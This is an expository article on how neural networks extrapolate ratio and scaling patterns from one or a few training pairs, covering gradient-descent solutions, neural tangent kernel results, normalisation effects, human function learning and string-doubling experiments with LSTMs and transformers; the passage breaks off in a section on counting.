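# Adding where they should multiply: how neural networks extend ratio and scaling patterns from few examples

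## One example, many possible rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights in small steps until the function's outputs come close to the correct outputs on a set of examples. The goal is usually to get good answers on inputs that were not among the examples, and much of machine learning research studies when that works. Ratio and scaling patterns are convenient for studying this question because they are simple enough that one can write out every competing answer exactly.

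Suppose a network is trained on one example, input 1 with output 2, and is then given the input 3. If it keeps the difference between input and output, it computes y = x + 1 and returns 4 (the additive rule). If it keeps the ratio, it computes y = 2x and returns 6 (the multiplicative rule). If it returns 2 for every input, it follows the constant rule. Many other functions also fit the example. At 3, x² + 1 gives 10, 2ˣ gives 8, and a straight line through (1, 2) can give any number. *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) uses the same puzzle with different numbers, where f(3) is 6 and f(4) could be 6, 7, 8 or anything else.

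Training adjusts the weights to reduce error on the training pairs, but every function just listed has zero error at x = 1, so reducing that error doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back at least to a 1980 definition by Tom Mitchell. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes that definition and divides bias into two kinds. Representational bias determines which rules a learner can express, and procedural bias determines the order in which it searches through them. A learner that can express only y = kx must learn y = 2x after seeing (1, 2). An ordinary network can express all three candidate rules, so which one it learns depends on its procedural bias.

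In a modern network this bias has several sources. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) list the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the formula for the error) and the optimisation method, and add that researchers don't understand well how these interact. Experimenters therefore tend to infer the bias from behaviour. They pick two rules that agree on every training input but disagree on at least one held-out input, train the network, and see which rule its held-out answers match. Kharitonov and Chaabouni do this with strings of symbols, using their lengths in place of numbers.

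Most of these tests involve extrapolation, which is prediction for inputs outside the training range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the extrapolation error as the average error over inputs that the training distribution could not produce. When a network is trained on a single pair, this average covers every input except the one in that pair.

### The amount of data and its diagnostic value

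Adding the pair (2, 4) rules out the additive rule x + 1, which gives 3 at x = 2, and the constant rule, which gives 2. The rule 2x still fits. A thousand more copies of (1, 2) would have ruled out neither, because any function that fits one copy fits them all. A diagnostic example is one on which the candidate rules give different answers.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. If a learner considers m rules equally likely and an example eliminates all but one, the example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule, which is about 1.6 bits for three rules and 10 bits for 1,024. A copy of (1, 2) removes none, because all the rules still under consideration already predict its output.

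Whether a pair is diagnostic depends on the rules being considered and on the other pairs. The function 2ˣ also gives 4 at x = 2, so separating it from doubling requires a third pair, such as (3, 6). On its own, (2, 4) is as ambiguous as (1, 2), since x + 2, 2x and a constant 4 all fit it, and telling them apart requires a pair at another input.

*An Ounce of Knowledge Is Worth a Ton of Data* (Gaines, 1989) measured how much the choice of examples can matter, using a program that induces if-then rules rather than a neural network. The complete set had 24 correct cases about fitting contact lenses. The program found the correct rules from 18 well-chosen critical cases, but it needed 90 on average when cases were drawn at random from the same 24. At least 66 of those 90 must have been repeats. Collecting 18 particular items out of 24 takes an average of 24 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/18), or about 84,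 random draws, so waiting for the informative cases to turn up would account for nearly all of the extra data.

A network may keep a rule even after a diagnostic example has logically excluded it. Donoway and colleagues' calculation assumes an ideal learner that discards every refuted hypothesis. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) describes a learner that does not. Suppose a green diamond is labelled "dax" and a purple circle "fep". A green circle could then be either, depending on whether colour or shape matters. If a purple diamond is also labelled "fep", someone looking for a rule concludes that shape is irrelevant and calls the green circle a "dax". For a learner that goes by overall resemblance to stored examples, the purple diamond doesn't help classify the green circle, because the two have no feature in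 common.

Dasgupta and colleagues measured this with points in a plane. They compared models trained on both colours in one shape with models whose training also included the second shape in only one colour, and recorded how much accuracy fell on the missing combination. Accuracy did not fall for a linear model, but it fell a great deal for a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged, came in between, and the larger networks were closer to the Gaussian process. So how a network uses (2, 4) after seeing (1, 2) still has to be tested.

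### Reading the rule off the slope

The check is easy for the three candidate rules, because after a pair (a, 2a) each of them is a straight line through that pair:

y = 2a + s(x − a)

Only the slope s differs.

| Rule | Formula after (a, 2a) | Slope s | Output at x = 0 | Answer to 3 after (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | y = 2a | 0 | 2a | 2 |
| Additive | y = x + a | 1 | a | 4 |
| Multiplicative | y = 2x | 2 | 0 | 6 |

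The slope test divides the difference between the network's predictions at a + h and a − h by 2h. A result near 0 points to the constant rule, near 1 to the additive rule, and near 2 to the multiplicative rule. A result of 1.5 points to none of them, and a network with that slope would output 5 for the input 3. For a pair with another ratio, (a, ka), the three slopes are 0, 1 and k.

One slope is not quite enough to identify the rule, though. The function x² + 1 passes through (1, 2), and its slope measured symmetrically around x = 1 is exactly 2 for every h. The test would label it multiplicative, yet its value at the query 3 is 10 instead of 6. A careful experimenter therefore checks that the network fits the training pair and that its slope is the same over several separate stretches.

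A rule can fit locally, meaning it is nearly right close to the training examples, and still be badly wrong far from them. The pair (100, 200) is consistent with always answering 200, adding 100, or doubling the input. For the input 101, these rules give 200, 201 and 202, so a test that allows a one percent error would pass all three. For the input 1,000, they give 200, 1,100 and 2,000.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, show the same thing with a curve. They trained small networks on y = x² for inputs between −3 and 3. A ReLU network builds its output from straight pieces, and beyond the last training point it continues the last piece. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so the continuation is roughly 6x − 9. That gives 15 at x = 4, close to the correct value of 16, but only 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

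With the number of units fixed at twelve, increasing the training points inside the range from 5 to 150 cut the error there from 0.399 to 0.052, almost entirely because the network placed its bends better. The pieces were still straight, however, and the outermost one still extended indefinitely.

Rocha and colleagues identify two conditions for correct extrapolation that are also useful for understanding the single pair. Representability means that the network can express the true rule exactly, and observability means that the data distinguish that rule from the others the network can express. Their ReLU networks fail the first condition on x², and more data from a limited range cannot fix that. The pair (1, 2) fails the second condition, because a ReLU network can express all three candidate rules and the pair does not distinguish between them.

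Not every network continues in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim to networks that output an unbounded number and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. They cite work by Kang and colleagues on networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as image classifiers. The outputs of these networks drift toward a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best single guess for the training data as a whole. With one training pair, that guess is the training output itself, so such a network would end up following the constant rule.

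### A fixed factor and a product of two inputs

People use "ratio" for two kinds of task that demand very different things of a network. In y = 2x, there is one input and the factor never changes, so the function is linear. On a balance scale, the turning effect of a weight is the weight times its distance from the pivot, and both vary from case to case. There is no fixed factor to find, because the factor for one input is the other input. For example, a weight of 2 at distance 3 gives 6, and doubling both inputs gives 4 × 6 = 24, four times as much.

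Xu and colleagues proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. In experiments, networks of other depths and widths did the same almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and straight-line fits explained over 99 percent of the variation in their predictions. A product of two inputs grows with the square of the distance from the origin along most such directions, so the network's predictions fall behind it however well the network did in training. Xu and colleagues found this failure on quadratic functions, which include weight times distance.

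In the same experiments, the networks extrapolated linear targets well only when the training inputs covered all directions. When the researchers restricted some input dimensions to negative values, or held one fixed, errors outside the training range became much larger.

The argument about straight lines from the origin does not rule out division. Speed, for example, is distance divided by time, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. But for a fixed distance, speed grows without limit as time approaches zero, and a function made of a finite number of straight pieces cannot do that.

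Wrong answers on a doubling task and a balance task can therefore have different causes. The network doing the doubling task may not have seen an example that distinguishes the right rule from others, while the network doing the balance task may have seen plenty of such examples and still be unable to express the rule beyond its training range.

### When a rule is a shortcut

If doubling was the intended rule, x + 1 could be called a shortcut, meaning a rule that fits the training data but fails on cases where the intended rule still holds. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the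 shapes moved. More pictures with the old arrangement would have fit both rules, just as more copies of (1, 2) fit both doubling and adding 1. Geirhos and colleagues note that enlarging a dataset rarely removes opportunities for shortcuts.

The definition depends on which cue is intended. In the star and moon pictures, shape was the intended cue because people sort such pictures by shape, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice is "in the eye of the beholder". More formal definitions also depend on what is intended. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three existing definitions, in which a shortcut fails when the data change, has no causal link to the answer, or breaks under tiny deliberate alterations of the input. The paper proposes another, which compares how far two features lead a model into error.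 Computing this requires the correct answers for cases where the features disagree, which a single ambiguous pair does not provide.

School arithmetic problems have the same ambiguity, but their wording resolves it. Degrande, Verschaffel and Van Dooren (2020) discuss a problem about two runners in which the gap between them stays constant. When one has run 3 laps, the other has run 15, so when the first has run 9, the second has run 21. Some children multiply by five and answer 45. That would be correct if 3 notebooks cost 15 euros and the exercise asked for the price of 9, where adding to get 21 would be the mistake. Some children do add where they should multiply, an error that is most typical of younger children but persists after instruction. Both problems use the same numbers, so a network that receives only the numbers cannot determine which rule applies.

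## Fitting one number pair with a line and with a ReLU network

A straight line, y = wx + b, is about the smallest model that can express all three candidate rules. It has two weights, the slope w and the offset b, and one can calculate their trained values by hand. These values depend on the size of the numbers in the training pair. Training on (1, 2) gives exactly x + 1, while training on (10, 20) gives a line close to 2x.

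### What gradient descent does to a line

Gradient descent is the usual way of training a network. At each step it moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and it moves a weight further if the error depends on it more strongly. Suppose both weights start at zero and the only training pair is (a, 2a). The error at the training input is

r = wa + b − 2a

and the loss is r²/2. The derivative of the loss is ra with respect to w and r with respect to b, so a step of size η subtracts ηra from w and ηr from b. Every step therefore changes w by a times as much as it changes b. Because both began at zero, w = ab holds throughout training. The weights stop moving once the line fits the pair, which means wa + b = 2a. Only one choice of weights meets both conditions:

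w = 2a²/(a² + 1) and b = 2a/(a² + 1)

Each step multiplies the error r by 1 − η(a² + 1), so the error goes to zero for any step size η below 2/(a² + 1). With a = 1 and η = 0.1, both weights take the values 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488 in successive steps as they approach 1.

| Training pair | Fitted line | Its answer at x = 2a | Constant, additive and multiplicative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.02x + 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
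| (1, 2) | x + 1 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| (3, 6) | 1.8x + 0.6 | 11.4 | 6, 9, 12 |
| (10, 20) | 1.98x + 0.198 | 39.8 | 20, 30, 40 |

Infinitely many lines pass through (1, 2), one for every w and b that add up to 2. Gradient descent from zero ends at the one with the smallest w² + b². That sum is 4 for both doubling (w = 2, b = 0) and the constant rule (w = 0, b = 2), and 2, the minimum, for the additive rule (w = 1, b = 1). The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general version of this result for linear models. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives a formula for the smallest weights when a model has more weights than independent examples, and for a single pair it reduces to the two fractions above.

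The fitted line also depends on the starting weights. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) includes a theorem that gradient descent on a one-layer linear network, if it reaches zero error, ends at the fitting weights closest to where it started. From w = 1 and b = 0, the closest weights that fit (1, 2) give the line 1.5x + 0.5, which gives 5 for the input 3 and matches none of the three rules. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that with a small penalty on the size of the weights, training ends near the smallest fitting weights from any start.

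When a = 1, gradient descent splits the required output equally between w and b. For the pair (1, 2) this gives x + 1, which matches the additive rule only because half of 2 is 1, the slope of that rule, so the result doesn't show a preference for adding. After the pair (1, 3), the same procedure gives 1.5x + 1.5, which matches neither the additive rule, x + 2, nor the multiplicative rule, 3x.

Either of two changes makes the line double every input exactly. Without b, the only way to fit (a, 2a) is w = 2. If b stays but the pair (2, 4) is added, the conditions w + b = 2 and 2w + b = 4 leave only w = 2 and b = 0, whatever the starting weights. Training reaches this second solution slowly, though. With small steps from zero, the line soon reaches about 1.5x + 0.8, which gives 2.3 and 3.8 where the correct outputs are 2 and 4. The remaining error then shrinks about 47 times more slowly than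 the error already removed. If training stopped at that point, the line would give about 5.3 for the input 3 instead of 6.

### The scale of the offset

The 1 in a² + 1 comes from the offset, because b acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Nothing requires that input to be 1. The following variation, an illustration rather than a published result, replaces it with a fixed number c, so that y = wx + vc and training adjusts w and v. The same argument as before gives

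slope = 2a²/(a² + c²) and offset = 2ac²/(a² + c²)

When a is much smaller than c, the slope is close to 0 and the line follows the constant rule. At a = c the slope is 1 and the offset is a, which is exactly the additive rule. As a grows beyond c, the slope approaches 2.

A change of units can therefore change the rule. Suppose c = 1 and the pair is 1 metre and 2 metres. In metres the pair is (1, 2), and the line adds one metre to every length. In centimetres it is (100, 200), the slope is 1.9998, and the line doubles lengths. In kilometres it is (0.001, 0.002), the slope is about 0.000002, and the line gives roughly 2 metres for every everyday length. Rescaling inputs before training is routine, and here it would determine which of the three rules the line follows without adding any information about which is right. Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that LSTMs, networks that read a sequence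 one item at a time, also switch rules as the training example gets longer.

### A very wide ReLU network on the same pair

The calculation for the line doesn't carry over directly to a ReLU network, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. Xu and colleagues therefore study a limiting case called the neural tangent kernel regime. The network has two layers and is infinitely wide, its weights start at random values, and gradient descent reduces the squared error in infinitely small steps. In this limit, the output behaves as if it were linear in the weights. Training then ends at the smallest coefficients that fit the data, as it did for the line. The line had only two features, x and 1, while the network has infinitely many.

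A function called the kernel, K(x, a), measures how far a training step on the input a moves the output at x. After the single pair (a, 2a), the prediction at x is 2a · K(x, a)/K(a, a). For the line, K(x, a) is xa + 1, and this expression gives back the fitted line from before. For the ReLU network, with a constant input of 1 to supply the offsets, the formula from Xu and colleagues works out, up to a constant factor, to

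K(x, a) = √(x² + 1) · √(a² + 1) · [2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]/2π

where θ is the angle between the vectors (x, 1) and (a, 1). The next table applies it to a few training sets that all agree with doubling. The ReLU figures are calculations for the limiting case, averaged over random starting weights, and not measurements on trained networks.

| Training pairs | Line at x = 3 | Wide ReLU network at x = 3 | Slope of the line | Slope of the ReLU network far to the right |
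|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 3.73 | 1 | 0.91 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6 | 5.61 | 2 | 1.61 |
| (1, 2), (1.5, 3), (2, 4) | 6 | 5.61 | 2 | 1.61 |
| (1, 2), (10, 20) | 6 | 5.94 | 2 | 1.95 |

After training on only the pair (1, 2), the network comes close to the additive rule for positive inputs. Its slope is 0.84 just to the right of x = 1 and 1.16 just to the left, so the average slope over a short interval around x = 1 is about 1. Far to the left, the slope is only 0.09, close to the constant rule's slope of 0. A single network can therefore come close to different rules over different input ranges.

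The pair (2, 4) is enough to determine the line but not this network, which can bend between and beyond the training points. Adding (1.5, 3) changes the network's prediction at 3 by less than 0.001, because it already predicted 2.997 at 1.5. A second pair at input 10 has a much larger effect and brings the network's slope at large inputs close to 2.

### Straight lines far from the data

Xu and colleagues' straight-line theorem describes the slope of a network's output along a direction v from the origin. As t grows, the slope over a further stretch beyond the point tv approaches a fixed number β. The gap between the slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, written O(1/t).

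The network's output bends only where a ReLU unit switches on or off. Far from the origin, the constant 1 that supplies the offsets is tiny compared with t, so moving further out turns the vector (tv, 1) through an angle of only about 1/t. Only units whose boundaries fall inside that angle can still switch, and if none do, the output is a sum of straight lines. Xu and colleagues point out that a finite network eventually becomes straight because it has a finite number of pieces, and their theorem shows how quickly this happens.

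The theorem doesn't determine which of the three rules a network follows, because all three are straight lines. The value of β depends on the training data and on the direction.

To check the theorem on networks of ordinary size, Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. The targets were quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots and sums of absolute values, with 20,000 training examples each. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of task and settings, they drew 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each direction outside the training range. The line explained over 99 percent of the variation in more than 96 percent of cases. The networks extrapolated correctly only on the sum of absolute values, which has corners but is straight along any ray from the origin, and even then only with suitable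 settings.

*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) considers the opposite arrangement, where the training data lie very far from the origin and the test point is near it. Many units still switch on or off near the origin, so the prediction there keeps a squared term. With a single pair (a, 2a) very far to the right, the kernel above gives approximately 0.32 + x + 0.64x² near zero, whereas doubling gives 2x. This does not contradict the theorem about distant test points, but it does mean that predictions outside the training range do not always follow a straight line.

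### Why the training inputs must cover every direction

A straight-line continuation is correct for a linear target only if its slope is correct. Xu and colleagues prove that, with d inputs, 2d well-chosen examples are enough to get the slope right in the limiting case. The examples have to include d mutually perpendicular directions and their exact opposites. For 32 inputs, that makes 64 examples. They also computed the limiting network's predictions for 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind, and the test error was zero up to rounding error.

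The opposites are necessary because a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training example receives no correction. In one dimension, and without offsets, half of the units respond only to positive inputs and half only to negative ones. Training on the pair (1, 2) adjusts only the first half, so on average the network returns 2x for positive x and 0 for negative x. Adding the pair (−1, −2) corrects the other half.

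The proof assumes there are no offsets. With offsets, the kernel formula fitted to (1, 2) and (−1, −2) gives only 4.5 at x = 3, whereas an ordinary line fitted to the same points is exactly 2x and gives 6.

A second theorem covers random examples, since ideal ones usually can't be chosen in practice. If the training distribution contains a connected region that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around the origin, the network's predictions converge to the linear target as the number of examples n grows. The proof divides the data into batches of 2d. Each batch has some chance of landing close to an ideal set, so the probability that every batch misses is at most δ^(n/2d) for some δ below 1 (with n/2d rounded down), which goes to zero as n grows. This argument fails for any number of examples if the distribution leaves out some directions.

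Xu and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 examples of a linear function of 1, 2 or 32 inputs, and varied which inputs the examples covered. In the full-coverage runs, the examples came from cubes or spheres reaching 5 or 10 from the origin, and the tests went as far out as 50. In the restricted runs, they fixed the first input at 0.1, or kept some or all of the inputs positive, or some or all of them negative. The restricted runs had larger errors, which a lack of data cannot explain because the number of examples was the same.

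Suppose the target is 3x₁ + 2x₂, but x₁ is always 0.1 in the training data. The training outputs are 0.3 + 2x₂, and a model with an offset can produce the 0.3 from the weight on x₁, the offset, or any mixture of the two. Another million examples with x₁ = 0.1 would fit all of these mixtures equally well. In effect, x₁ has become a second constant input, like c in the illustration above, and training divides the 0.3 between the two constant inputs according to their size, not what they represent.

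*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes the same limitation for networks whose features change during training. Training corrects the output using only the training examples' gradients, the directions in which those examples push the weights. A test input that depends on other directions gets weak or ambiguous corrections. In a network trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4, those five classes formed clear clusters in this gradient space, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed. This experiment supports the mechanism, but it involved classification and didn't test which numerical rule a network would follow.

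### Other units and normalisation

The straight-line behaviour comes from the ReLU units. Xu and colleagues also trained networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, and with cosine and squaring units. These networks extrapolated well when the unit resembled the target function. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions if the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate the other targets well. Squaring units extrapolated quadratics in a two-layer network but failed in a four-layer one, where repeated squaring produces higher powers. Units that multiply their inputs likewise build the needed operation into the network.

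Training can fail to reach the right weights even when a network has the right kind of unit. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, trained a single unit computing x + sin²(ax) on data from the same formula with a = 1. Although they started a between 0.7 and 1.3, most runs settled at a wrong value nearby, and only a small minority reached 1.

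A normalisation layer can stop a network from extending even a linear pattern indefinitely. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that an infinitely wide network that uses layer normalisation at least once has a bounded average output, however far the input is from the training data. That average therefore cannot equal 2x or x + a for every x, since both are unbounded.

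They also trained ordinary networks, with two layers of 128 ReLU units, on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without normalisation, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data. With a normalisation layer, their outputs soon levelled off on all three datasets, and the layer's position made little difference. The slope is then zero, as in the constant rule, although the output need not level off at a value from the training data. Such a network can therefore look multiplicative close to its training pairs and constant far away.

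### Representation as the criterion

Rocha and colleagues treat the representation as the deciding factor in the results on ReLU networks, whereas Xu and colleagues emphasise training and the coverage of the data. Under Rocha and colleagues' criterion, exactness at inference, a system generalises outside its training data only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A close fit to a curve inside the training range doesn't meet this criterion. In this view, ReLU networks succeed on linear targets because they can compute linear functions exactly.

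Their positive example is the absolute value of x, which is made of two straight pieces. A ReLU network trained on an interval containing the corner extrapolates it with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight pieces, but a network trained on three of the teeth doesn't continue the other forty-seven, because the training data have to include every bend.

Rocha and colleagues also warn against extending the theorem of Xu and colleagues to smoother units without measuring. They trained 15 networks on x² between −3 and 3 using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. Although a GELU unit is flat on one side and rises on the other, 14 of the networks grew without bound on both sides, because they contained units facing each way. One network with 64 units returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. A sigmoid network,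 whose units level off on both sides, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

For the doubling problem the criterion explains less, since a ReLU network can compute both 2x and x + 1 exactly. Training data that include every bend in the target don't seem to be enough either. A linear target has no bends, yet the networks in the restricted experiments of Xu and colleagues extrapolated it badly. The single unit of Belcak and Wattenhofer could represent the right formula exactly, but training usually failed to find it. Ziomek and colleagues note that even with layer normalisation, some weight settings fit the data and still give unbounded outputs, so the bound in their theorem depends on how training selects the weights. Representability rules out some extrapolations, but predicting which of the remaining rules a network learns also requires knowing the scale of its inputs, its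 starting weights and the directions its data cover.

### What people infer from a few points

People face the same ambiguity and bring different assumptions to it. In *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012) describe the case of a single training point. They thought it unreasonable to expect people to generalise from one point, so they tested a two-input version instead. Participants saw two bars and adjusted a third to predict its length, with no numbers shown. All 40 training examples lay on a single line through the square of possible inputs, and the test covered the whole square. ReLU networks have trouble with this kind of narrow training data.

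The five functions were one of the two inputs alone, their average, their product, their difference and the larger of the two. Each participant saw a function either in its original form or rotated, which turns xy into x(1 − y) but keeps the training points on a line. For every original function, most of the people who saw it gave answers that fitted it better than any alternative. One participant described the product as "fraction multiplication". For the rotated versions, the true function was the most common best fit in only two of the five cases. With rotation, the average error rose from 0.092 to 0.140 for the product and from 0.071 to 0.151 for the average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner that relied only on distances between points would do equally well on both versions. People seem to have used rules they already knew to fill in the directions the training points didn't cover, and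 they did worse when the rule was unfamiliar.

Lucas and colleagues modelled this with a prior, a set of assumptions about which functions are likely before any data arrive. The prior gives the most weight to a family of linear functions, centred on an offset of 0 and a slope of 1 for each input. Applied to a single input and the pair (1, 2), ignoring noise and the other families, this family predicts 1.5x + 0.5. Gradient descent reached the same line from w = 1 and b = 0, because both methods choose the line through (1, 2) whose slope and offset are closest to 1 and 0.

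Some evidence suggests that people's assumptions favour ratios. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reports a well-established tendency for people extrapolating linear functions to lean toward a zero offset, or y = kx. A language model generated the function-learning problems in that work to resemble real-world ones, and about 75 percent of them were linear, mostly with positive slopes and offsets near zero. A person who expects an offset near zero has a reason to prefer 2x to x + 1 after seeing (1, 2), whereas training a line from zero weights adjusts the offset like any other weight. But the people in the study had practised on inputs from 30 to 70 on a scale of 100, so the data do not show what people would do after a single pair.

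## Doubling a string after one training example

The calculations for a straight line and a very wide ReLU network describe idealised training on one pair. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested whether ordinary networks trained on one pair add or multiply, using string lengths as the numbers. The only training example maps l copies of the letter a to 2l copies of the letter b, so with l = 3 the network learns to answer aaa with bbbbbb.

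After training, the researchers gave the network strings of every length m from l − 3 to l + 3 and compared its outputs with three rules. The constant rule gives 2l letters, the additive rule gives m + l, and the multiplicative rule gives 2m. If l was 20, for example, the rules give 40, 43 and 46 letters, respectively, for an input of 23 letters.

Every correct output is a run of b's followed by an end marker, so all that matters is that the network puts the marker in exactly the right place. When the input is one letter longer than the training input, adding and doubling differ by a single b.

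### The networks and their training

Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared four kinds of network, each with an encoder that turns the input string into numbers and a decoder that uses those numbers to write the output one symbol at a time. The plain LSTM's decoder starts from the encoder's final state and has no other access to the input. An LSTM with attention can also use the encoder's state at every position. The convolutional network combines each symbol with its immediate neighbours and learns a separate code for each position. The transformer uses attention throughout and marks positions with fixed wave patterns. All four have a one-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder, mostly with 512 units, and represent each symbol by 16 numbers.

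For each value of l, the researchers trained each kind of network 100 times with different random seeds. Each run made 3,000 passes over the single example using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The decoder received the correct previous letters during training but continued from its own output at test time. To discourage memorisation, the researchers used dropout, which switched off each unit with probability 0.5 at every training step. All the networks started from random weights, unlike pretrained transformers, which have already been trained on text containing a great deal of arithmetic.

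### Two ways to measure the rule

The simpler measure is the fraction of perfect agreement (FPA), the share of training runs whose outputs match a rule on every test input. If 94 of 100 runs double all seven test lengths, the FPA for doubling is 0.94. A run that doubles six of them and misses the last by one letter counts as a failure, just as a run that ignores its input does.

Description length gives partial credit. Kharitonov and Chaabouni compute it with the online code (also called the prequential code), which treats learning as a form of data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a list of outputs. Both already have the inputs and identical untrained networks, and they have agreed on every detail of training. Alice sends the first output in full, at a fixed cost c, and both train their networks on it. From then on she encodes each output using the probability that the current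 network assigns to it, so outputs that the network expects are cheap to send. After each one, both retrain from the original starting weights with the new pair included. For k outputs the total cost is

L = c − log p₁(y₂ | x₂) − log p₂(y₃ | x₃) − … − log pₖ₋₁(yₖ | xₖ)

where pₜ is the probability from the network trained on the first t pairs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the experiments the real training pair always comes first, and the later outputs come from the rule under test. The researchers leave out c, which is the same for every rule.

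The next table gives an example with invented probabilities. The network has trained on l = 10, and Alice then sends the outputs for inputs of 11 and 12 letters.

| Rule | First output and its probability | Second output and its probability | L in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 21 letters, 0.60 | 22 letters, 0.90 | 0.51 + 0.11 = 0.62 |
| Multiplicative | 22 letters, 0.30 | 24 letters, 0.80 | 1.20 + 0.22 = 1.43 |
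| Constant | 20 letters, 0.05 | 20 letters, 0.50 | 3.00 + 0.69 = 3.69 |

The second probability comes from a network that has also trained on the rule's first output. A rule can therefore have a short description length either because the network already follows it or because one more example is enough to teach it. FPA depends only on what the network does after training on the original pair, but description length can rank two rules that no run follows perfectly, which FPA cannot do. If half the runs add and half double, the description lengths averaged over runs can look the same as if every run were undecided between the two.

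Alice never sends any weights, because Bob recreates them by training. But according to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the total number of bits she sends still includes the information in the learned model. To isolate it, they subtract the bits needed to encode the same outputs with the final network and call the remainder the regret. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the bits the final network would be expected to need for the same number of new examples. For exact rules like these, either correction should be small if the final network fits the rule well, since a network that is nearly certain of the right output can encode it in almost no bits.

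### The same LSTM adds at one length and doubles at another

Here are the results for the doubling task, with description lengths averaged over the runs. An asterisk marks a rule whose description length is significantly shorter than the others'.

| Network | l | FPA: additive | FPA: multiplicative | FPA: constant | L: additive | L: multiplicative | L: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
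| LSTM without attention | 5 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.12 | 50.83 | 18.60 |
| | 10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.68* | 26.58 | 25.15 |
| | 15 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 19.24 | 4.67* | 43.65 |
| | 20 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 25.42 | 0.31* | 57.32 |
| LSTM with attention | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 45.88 | 77.86 | 0.01* |
| | 10 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 13.69 | 18.16 | 26.44 |
| | 15 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 20.18 | 4.07* | 46.36 |
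| | 20 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 30.26 | 1.40* | 58.84 |
| Convolutional | 5 to 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | over 318 | over 346 | 0.00* |
| Transformer | 5 to 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | over 38 | over 50 | under 3.5* |

After training on 10 letters, 95 of 100 LSTMs without attention added, and after training on 20, 94 of 100 doubled. The architecture and training procedure were the same in both cases, and both examples had a ratio of exactly two. Someone who tested only one of these lengths would have concluded that LSTMs add or that they multiply, depending on which length they chose.

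At l = 5, only four of the LSTMs without attention followed any of the three rules on every input. Their description lengths were about equal for adding and the constant rule, and far longer for doubling. The LSTM with attention started out clearly following the constant rule at l = 5. In both versions, the slope of output length against input length thus rose with l, much as the slope of the one-pair line rises with the size of its input.

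Of the 100 networks with attention at l = 10, 40 added, 28 doubled and 18 repeated the training output. So 86 followed one of the three rules exactly, and the random seed determined which. This split isn't visible in the average description lengths. According to the paper's text, most of these networks switch to approximating the additive rule, but fewer than half matched it perfectly. The text also describes the constant rule's description length as falling with l, but in the paper's table it rises from 0.01 to 58.84.

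The transformers and convolutional networks repeated the training output at every length, in every run. Untrained position codes can't fully explain this result for the convolutional network. Training on l letters never adjusts its codes for later input positions, but the network also repeated its output for inputs shorter than l, where all the codes had been trained.

Both architectures have a perfect score for the constant rule, but at l = 20 the description length for doubling was 346 nats for the convolutional network and 51 for the transformer. Either the transformer gave the doubled outputs a higher probability in its first predictions, or it learned faster from the extra examples, but the total description length isn't enough to tell which.

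### Counting and tripling

In a second task, the training pair maps l copies of a to l copies of b, and the test inputs range from l − 10 to l + 10 letters. A network could generalize by copying the input's length, which the researchers call counting, or by repeating the training output. This task can't distinguish adding from multiplying, because adding zero and multiplying by one give the same answer.

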